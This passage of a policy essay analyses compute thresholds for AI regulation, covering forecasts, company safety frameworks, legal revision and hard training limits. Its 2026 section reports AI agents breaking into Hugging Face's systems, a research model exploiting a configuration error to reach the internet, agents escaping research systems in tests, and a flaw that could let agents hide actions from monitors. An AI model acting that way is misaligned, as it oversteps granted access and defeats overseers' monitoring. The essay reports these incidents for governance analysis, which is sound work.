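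Specialised models are the clearest exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool that researchers set to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. No threshold for general-purpose models would cover a tool of this size. President Biden's executive order therefore had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such thresholds make sense. Biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold could cover a great many developers, and there is little evidence on how the tools'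 abilities grow with compute.

Reasoning models pose a different problem because they shift some compute from training to inference. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference. Its other suggestion, which it acknowledges is a fudge, is to cover any model that is as capable as those above the threshold.

### Why a filter suits tests better than pauses

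Test results remain useful after other developers catch up. Once testing identifies the first model with a dangerous capability, governments know what smaller developers may soon be able to build. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the interval to prepare, for example by using the more advanced models to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. For this purpose, the filter only needs to catch the first such model.

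In the calculation above, a developer could train the same dangerous model with just under 10^26 FLOP after three and a half years, and a pause clause triggered at 10^26 would not apply to that run. To prevent the capability from spreading, the clause would have to catch every later run as well as the first, and drift makes this harder each year.

False positives also do more harm when a threshold triggers a pause instead of testing. Testing a harmless model takes staff time and perhaps a few weeks, while pausing a harmless run leaves thousands of chips without their planned work, and the developer may not be able to prove the model safe until it has finished training. Heim and Koessler are more willing to base strict measures on compute alone if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. This would limit the harm from unnecessary pauses, but a higher threshold would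 miss even more of the later runs.

A compute trigger makes more sense for precautions that a developer must take before training. If thieves might copy a model during training, security has to be in place before the developer has anything to test.

### The objection about burden

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that AI developers already want to use less compute for the same result because they have to pay for it, and that a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. American banking law also treats banks differently according to size, but banks generally want to grow. The price of computation keeps falling too. According to Ball, one rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has as much computing power as a leading US government supercomputer from 2022.

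Ball thinks this leaves legislators with two bad choices. If they keep the number at about 10^26 FLOP, it will eventually cover much of the AI industry, although models have so far caused little obvious harm. If they raise it as the most advanced models use more compute, it will apply only to the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below it. He gives the example of a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth of the parameters. Its training compute did not necessarily fall by the same factor, because compute also depends on the amount of training data.

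Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, argued in the same year that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misdescribes what existing laws use thresholds for. They still accept much of the objection about regulatory burden, because cheaper chips bring more developers into scope without making a run of 10^26 FLOP any more dangerous. They acknowledge that raising the threshold for this reason means accepting more risk.

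The burden depends on what the threshold triggers. A company that can pay for 10^26 FLOP can also afford to send a notification, and Ball would allow reporting requirements for the largest runs. His claim that the largest companies test anyway is a weaker reason to exempt them, because without a legal duty they can choose what to test and what to publish, and a government can't easily check their results.

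### How many models the thresholds catch

The objection can be tested against forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate how much computation all AI work will use, assuming it grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assume 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run used about 90% of the total. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get the ranges in the table.

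| Median forecast (90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, whereas the last counts only each year's new models. Counted yearly, the median forecasts imply that new models above 10^25 FLOP would increase from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, and those above 10^26 FLOP from 7 to 34. Raising the threshold once would only delay the problem, because the median forecast for models above 10^27 FLOP rises from 2 at the end of 2026 to 27 at the end of 2028.

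The relative threshold catches a steadier number of models, but this is partly because Kumar and Manning's forecast assumes that compute is divided among the largest and smaller models in much the same way every year. Under that assumption, the number of models near the largest can hardly change. Past counts are better evidence. From 2020 to 2023, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7, 19, 16 and 11, while the total above 10^23 FLOP grew from 2 to 54. The number near the largest run also jumps when the largest runs stop growing. The forecast gives 31 for 2024, when the largest run in the data, GPT-4o's, was smaller than the previous year's largest.

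A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 if investment and the number of developers differ from the trend. This is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database probably covers models near the frontier well and smaller ones badly, since only 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP count as notable. Forecasts from this database will therefore miss more of the models above a fixed threshold as the frontier moves further past it.

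Later counts fit the forecast for 10^25 FLOP so far. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above that level. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. This is a weak test because they already knew of about 30 such models in April 2025. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but that could be above it. If all of them were, the count would be 55, which is more than the median for the end of 2025.

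Only two models on the list have estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 became the third in July 2025, bringing the total to the bottom of the range for the end of that year.

So far, the number of companies has grown much less than the number of models. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The Saudi oil company Aramco is one of the 12, with a model just above the European threshold, which is an early sign of the spread that Ball predicted. But overseeing 12 companies is manageable for a regulator, particularly if each company can use the same testing procedure for all its models. The legal count will differ from Epoch AI's. The EU does not regulate models available only elsewhere, and it may not treat video generators as general-purpose models, but companies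 that modify a large model may acquire duties of their own.

### What outsiders can learn about undisclosed compute

These forecasts are harder to check when developers keep their training compute secret. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues report that other leading developers had become similarly reluctant to share even basic details. Epoch AI counted 70 notable models from 2023 and had training compute figures for 44 of them. Its *Data on AI Models* lists the lack of public information as the main limit on its coverage.

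If a company keeps a model's size and the amount of training data secret, researchers estimate its training compute from clues such as the number of chips, the length of the run or a remark about its cost. Epoch AI, for instance, estimated Mistral Large's compute from its reported training cost and the price a French cloud company charged for chips. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and none of the nine is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The public figures are therefore least reliable for the main companies a frontier rule would cover.

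When there are no such clues, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute among models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to convert the unknown model's score into a compute estimate. The final estimate is the median across tests. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, so an outsider relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

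The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because better training techniques raise scores without more compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on the compute used for each answer. The estimates also cannot be used to test whether compute still predicts capability, because the method is based on the assumption that it does.

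These estimates are good enough to show which developers a regulator should ask for exact figures, and to tell whether a model is above or below the threshold when it differs by a factor of ten. They cannot settle a closer case such as Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP based on its test scores. A relative threshold makes the problem worse because a developer needs to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may be keeping secret.

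A reporting duty gives the regulator the developer's own number, which a cloud provider can help check. Checking is harder when a company trains in its own data centres, because there is no outside provider to ask. Transformer considers secret runs very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. Outside estimates usually come too late for a pause clause, because researchers can rarely estimate a model's compute before the developer announces the model, and by then the training run is usually over.

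## Triggers that move with the technology in company frameworks and in law

A developer can track its own training compute during a run, which outside researchers cannot do. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used this to set relative thresholds in their safety frameworks. They committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute had grown by a set factor since the previous tests. Such a trigger does not become outdated as a fixed threshold does, because growth is always measured from the latest tests. Legislators have instead kept fixed numbers and asked an authority to review them.

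### Testing by the growth in effective compute

These frameworks grew out of work by ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals helped Anthropic write its policy and published a general outline a few days after the policy came out. OpenAI's framework, published three months later, has a similar structure. In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Anthropic described the structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

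Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), adopted that September, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

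The table converts these factors into months, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year, as the largest runs have done since 2020.

| Framework | Rise in effective compute between tests | Interval if methods improve 3× a year | Interval if methods improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

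At a single company the growth is less smooth, since a new model often uses far more effective compute than the one before it. If it uses 15 times as much, Anthropic's rule calls for a test 27% of the way through training, Google DeepMind's for one at 40%, and OpenAI's for three, at 13%, 27% and 53%. Partly trained models are hard to test because they have not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out many of their abilities. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning just for these tests, and admitted that performance might not rise steadily with compute midway through a run.

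### How a rise in compute could stop a run

In Anthropic's original policy, compute only determined when staff had to test a model for danger. They looked for signs that it was approaching the next "AI safety level", a set of precautions loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. A model needed the third level, for example, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that an AI system would have to master to copy itself and survive without human help.

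If the tests gave a warning, staff would check whether the precautions for the next level were ready. For the third level, these were mainly security measures to stop thieves copying the model's parameters. If the measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training; otherwise, it would pause the run and investigate whether the warning was genuine.

If the investigation found that the tests had been too sensitive, Anthropic could write new ones, amend the policy with its board's approval and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would immediately lock down the parameters, and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.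 It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe.

None of the three companies has tied a pause to a fixed number of FLOP or dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does include fixed numbers, because it explains how the company complies with Californian and European law and so covers the same models as those laws. But a model that passes the legal threshold only has to undergo a risk assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to hold it back based on the risk it finds. OpenAI says its own Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

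A model could become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic designed them to give early warning, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D, the warning signs appear at D/6. In the worst case, staff test just before that point and find nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold rise, at 4 × D/6, or two thirds of D. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can continue while staff complete the tests.

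### When a developer misjudges its own progress

That remaining factor of 1.5 also has to cover any error in the estimate of effective compute. If a developer thinks its methods have become twice as efficient since the last test but they have actually become three times as efficient, the error uses up the whole factor.

Errors of this size are easy to make. Anthropic proposed measuring effective compute by tracking a model's capabilities, for instance its prediction error on a set of test data. But prediction error falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose it falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.05, close to what early research on scaling laws found. A fourfold increase in compute then reduces prediction error by only about 7%. If staff measure prediction error 2% too high, the true effective compute is about 1.5 times their estimate.

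Prediction error may also miss gains from post-training entirely, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. Heim and Koessler's lowest figure for the gain from post-training is equivalent to five times more training compute, which exceeds Anthropic's fourfold interval. A measure based on prediction error might still not trigger a test.

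A developer could also multiply its FLOP count by an assumed rate of progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the developer assumes that its methods improve threefold a year, it schedules the next test for 6.1 months after the last one (see the next table).

| True yearly gain in efficiency | When a fourfold rise really occurs | Rise by the time of the scheduled test |
|---|---|---|
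| 3× | 6.1 months | 4.0× |
| 6× | 4.9 months | 5.7× |
| 10× | 4.3 months | 7.4× |
| 16× | 3.8 months | 9.4× |

With a true gain of 6, the test is more than five weeks late and the sixfold margin is barely enough. With a gain of 10, the test is about eight weeks late, and a model could go from showing no warning signs to being dangerous without a test in between. The margin is too small once the true gain exceeds about 6.6, which is well within the range of published estimates.

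Anthropic's calendar rule provided protection here, because its three-month limit didn't depend on an estimate of efficiency. Effective compute would have to grow about 1,300-fold a year to grow sixfold in three months. With six months between tests, 36-fold growth a year would be enough, and fivefold growth in training compute combined with a 7.2-fold gain in efficiency would produce that. A short time limit can therefore be more reliable than a sophisticated measure of compute.

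The estimate is also difficult to check from outside. Outsiders can confirm the number of FLOP from a cloud company's records, but the efficiency gain depends on methods that the developer keeps secret. A developer in a hurry has a reason to pick a low figure, and could do so without lying because the range of plausible figures is wide.

### How the intervals disappeared

Anthropic moved away from these numbers in two steps, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, the company kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin, on the grounds that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

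The same revision removed another relative number. Under the 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if it could acquire the relevant abilities through post-training for less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic explained that specific methods like this could become outdated as research advanced. Ratios, like fixed thresholds, can become outdated when training practice changes. For DeepSeek's R1, post-training took an estimated 20% of the compute, so a test that allowed for only 1% could badly underestimate what a determined developer would get out of a model.

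The July 2026 version has no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company itself judges what counts as significant.

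OpenAI made a similar change. The main text of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has no doubling rule. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal systems that act on their own and represent a substantial advance. If a model might pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a suitable point during development to test it. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often. A rule triggered by a doubling of compute is poorly suited to such models. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision also replaced the sixfold figure with a general commitment to regular testing.

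Thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research still use relative measures. One of OpenAI's criteria for the most serious level is that a model makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and it gives an example in units of effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years' progress happens in one year, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

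Measuring this is harder than the example suggests. If compute still grows threefold, a 27-fold improvement in efficiency makes effective compute grow 81-fold. But Scher's mean estimate of efficiency improvement in recent years, before any such acceleration, was already higher than 27-fold. A company that measured its past and current progress in different ways could therefore detect a false doubling or miss a real one. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

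### Why Anthropic no longer promises to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the February 2026 rewrite, still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This commitment was the last step between a compute trigger and a pause, since training had to stop if tests revealed a dangerous ability and the safeguards were missing, whatever other companies were doing.

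The rewrite made that link conditional. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

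Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it makes a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match their precautions.

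The commitments leave out many situations between these two cases. If several companies are close together and only one is careless, neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but the decision then belongs to its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve the decision.

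Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company does nothing about the models others are training. But outsiders can now learn much less from a test result. The old policy required a halt if a model had a dangerous ability and the safeguards were missing. To tell whether the new policy requires one, an outsider would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is and what it believes about its rivals' safeguards.

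OpenAI's 2025 framework kept a stricter rule on paper. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked area, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it controls the condition for resuming. It may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer.

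### What stopped training in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The first reason it gave was that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July. The second was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI used the pause to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring.

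OpenAI gave no figure for training compute in its account. Size did influence which runs it held back. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement came out, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour. But the company chose to delay the largest run only after the incident and the test results.

In 2023, OpenAI had described a very similar hypothetical case. In the example, staff discover a better way of prompting models and forecast that one model will reach the Critical level for cyberattacks within six months, so the company stops training that model until it can reduce the risk. In Astra's case, however, some training met the new security requirements and went ahead, while a significant number of other tasks involving the model remained paused. OpenAI had also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update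 the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it in August, when models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

One of the new rules resembles a pause clause on a small scale. Automated monitors watch reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If staff can't do so, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. The trigger can be observed while the activity can still be stopped. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activities it covers. Because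 the rule's scope is set by comparison with a named earlier model, OpenAI doesn't have to convert a new model's abilities into FLOP.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found software flaws that let them out. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI itself decided that it was safe to resume. It told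 the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company's chief executive said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing it enough to make it safe.

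This is the only one of the three cases in which a company acted before using the compute, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a compute threshold. But Anthropic, too, gave no sign that it was responding to an amount of compute. Presumably it expected the next model to be more capable and therefore more worth stealing, which it could know without a threshold. Anthropic also introduced, on a trial basis, a 14-day wait before it uses any new model that "advances the frontier" for research into better AI. That is a relative trigger, though Lotz gives no formula for which models qualify.

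A threshold would have added little in these cases because the companies already had more direct information about their models. It would matter more for a company that had no incident to respond to or did not want to look for dangerous abilities. The 2026 pauses are not evidence of how such a company would behave, because they were all voluntary and the companies publicised them.

### Changing the number by law

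A company can rewrite its framework within weeks. Changing a legal threshold takes longer, and the delay depends on who has the power to change it. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

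The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs become 25 times larger in two years, but only about 2.2 times larger during a six-month objection period. Even with time for drafting and consultation, the formal procedure would allow a revision every year or so. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the Commission should use its power to raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but gives weaker support for lowering it to catch smaller models that have acquired the same dangerous abilities.

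California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department cannot change the 10^26 figure on its own. If the legislature acted on the first recommendations during 2027, the new number would normally apply from January 2028, two years after the law took effect. SB 53 also directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. These criteria suit an ordinary count of FLOP and make it harder to switch to effective compute.

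The vetoed SB 1047 would have been more flexible. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation, with 10^26 FLOP applying until it did. But the bill also required a training cost of more than $100 million, a figure that could be adjusted only for inflation. The agency could therefore have raised the effective trigger as far as it liked but could hardly have lowered it. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP to catch more efficient models, a run of that size would have cost only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the law would not have covered it.

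The reporting thresholds in President Biden's executive order were also provisional. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, but the original figures were still in force when President Trump revoked the order. A power to revise thresholds does little unless the responsible office uses it before the rule is revoked.

### Thresholds adjusted by formula

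A legislature could avoid this dependence on later decisions by writing the adjustment into the law. An efficiency-adjusted reporting threshold starts from the compute that a reference method needs to reach a worrying level of capability. If that is 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose methods are four times as efficient must report any run above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because its model would be about as capable. This closes the loophole that lets a company stay below a fixed threshold by using better algorithms.

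It is difficult to decide whose estimate of efficiency to use. If each developer supplies its own, the rule has the same weakness as the company frameworks, but understating a gain would exempt a model from the law instead of only delaying a test. To challenge the figure, the regulator would have to understand the developer's secret methods. Officials could instead publish one rate for everybody, but the evidence supports a wide range. Rates of 3 and 16 a year lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of 28 after two years, and at the higher rate the law would soon cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

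A legislature could also fix the rate in advance, for example by cutting the threshold to a third every year. Developers would know the number years ahead and could still apply it before training. But any error in the rate would compound. If methods improved sixfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

Efficiency adjustments may not be worth the extra complexity for a duty to report. If the aim is to know about the most powerful models at any time, a simple threshold that officials raise every year or two is enough and is easier to enforce. Efficiency adjustments are more useful when a rule has to keep a particular capability out of reach for years.

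## Hard limits on training compute that must be lowered over time

Some researchers and campaigners want to keep a particular level of capability out of reach for years. They propose a hard limit on training compute that would apply to every training run in the world until people know how to build more capable models safely. Supporters expect to lower the limit repeatedly, because an outdated one may let developers legally train the models that governments wanted to prevent, whereas an outdated reporting threshold leads a regulator to look at the wrong models.

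### Why stop training rather than use

Supporters want to act before training because a finished model is much harder to control. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its parameters are easy to copy, since those of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte. Training leaves many copies on different chips, and no government can yet prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. If governments stopped training before then, people could keep using existing models freely.

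Barnett would also rule out models that are not dangerous in themselves but could substantially help develop dangerous ones. The limit must therefore be lower than one that only prevents models from causing a catastrophe directly.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a white paper on a "Compute Pause Button", Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on tests instead of compute limits, because tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. They accept that compute measures risk only indirectly, but a regulator can act on it before the model exists. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, raised a similar concern in November 2026, after Amodei proposed safety tests with government power to block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams, they argued that nobody can yet reliably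 determine what dangers a model will pose, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval.

Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy, but they see this as a reason not to base a hard limit on it. The disagreement is largely about which mistake is worse. Stopping a harmless run wastes money and delays a useful model, while allowing a dangerous one might cause irreversible damage. Someone who thinks such damage is fairly likely can accept a limit that stops many harmless runs.

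### The proposed limits

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster as examples from regulatory proposals in which crossing the figure leads to closer scrutiny. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second has about 100,000 H100 chips, and at 40% of that speed it would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. Inspectors would therefore have to check what permitted clusters are doing as well as their size. The white paper suggests building tamper-proof FLOP counters into chips, requiring licences to use the chips and keeping a global register of who has them, though not all of these tools are ready.

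To account for better training methods, it proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limit using a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched the previous best score with a quarter of the compute, the panel could cut the limit to a quarter. For this purpose, the tests need to measure only general ability, not every possible danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The margin would also have to cover improvements in training methods between meetings. With annual meetings, the limit would be three times too high just before each meeting if methods improve threefold a year, and ten times too high if they improve tenfold. The panel could also miss efficient methods that developers keep secret.

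The regime in *The Closing Window* follows a draft international agreement from Barnett's colleagues at MIRI. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. As well as adjusting the compute limit, they would restrict research that makes it less effective, such as work on more efficient methods or on training across many separate sites.

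A government can also limit a researcher's total computation or the hardware used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives as examples a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month and a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, about five H100 chips. The works it cites on thresholds for reporting, monitoring or possibly banning training include Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), whose subtitle calls for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence".

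Another design has two compute limits that can rise or fall. Above the lower limit, government inspectors would supervise the training run and could pause it at any time. Above the higher one, nobody could train without special permission. Both limits would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capability. If somebody discovered a more efficient training method, an international board of experts would vote quickly to lower the limits. Developers would have to count all the compute behind a model, including that of any earlier model that generated its training data, so that they could not avoid the limits by training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

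Suppose the limits rose by 0.05% a day, or about 20% a year. If training methods became three times as efficient that year, the board would have to cut the limits by two-thirds to compensate, leaving them at 40% of their original level. The most capable legal model could then improve only as much as 20% more compute would allow. But the increases would be automatic and the cuts would need a vote, so if the board failed to agree, the limits would loosen while methods improved.

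### A pause without a compute figure

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of a US bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no compute figure for the ban or the pause, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports only that the pause would cover "certain advanced AI models".

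A definition based on abilities does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But developers would want to know before training whether their next model counts as advanced, because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Officials would probably need something they can measure in advance, and compute is the obvious candidate. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation, reports that another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve.

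The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide wrote about it, and the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### How fast a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall

To keep a given capability out of reach, the limit on training compute must fall as fast as the compute needed to achieve that capability. This means dividing the limit each year by *a*, the factor by which efficiency improves in a year.

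The table shows the limit for gains of 3 and 10 a year. It also shows how many H100 chips could complete a run at the limit in a year, assuming they work at 40% of peak speed.

| Years after the start | Limit at a = 3 | H100s needed | Limit at a = 10 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 10^25 FLOP | 800 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 270 | 10^24 | 80 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 90 | 10^23 | 8 |
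| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 30 | 10^22 | fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10 | 10^21 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 3 | 10^20 | fewer than 1 |

Suppose inspectors cannot find a single computer with eight H100s, which performs about 10^23 FLOP in a year, a hundredth of the starting limit. If methods improve threefold a year, a limit introduced in January 2027 falls to that level after ln(100) / ln(3) years, or 4.2 years, in March 2031. If they improve tenfold a year, it falls to that level after two years, in January 2029.

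These dates depend on what inspectors can find. If they could miss 100 chips, the limit would reach that size after 1.9 years at a = 3 and 11 months at a = 10. If they could find everything larger than one consumer graphics card with a tenth of an H100's speed, the limit would take 8.2 or 3.9 years to reach that size. Each tenfold improvement in detection adds about two years at a = 3 and one year at a = 10. Falling chip prices shorten these times. If an evader has a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of chips, and a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, the time for the eight-chip computer drops from 4.2 years to 3.1.

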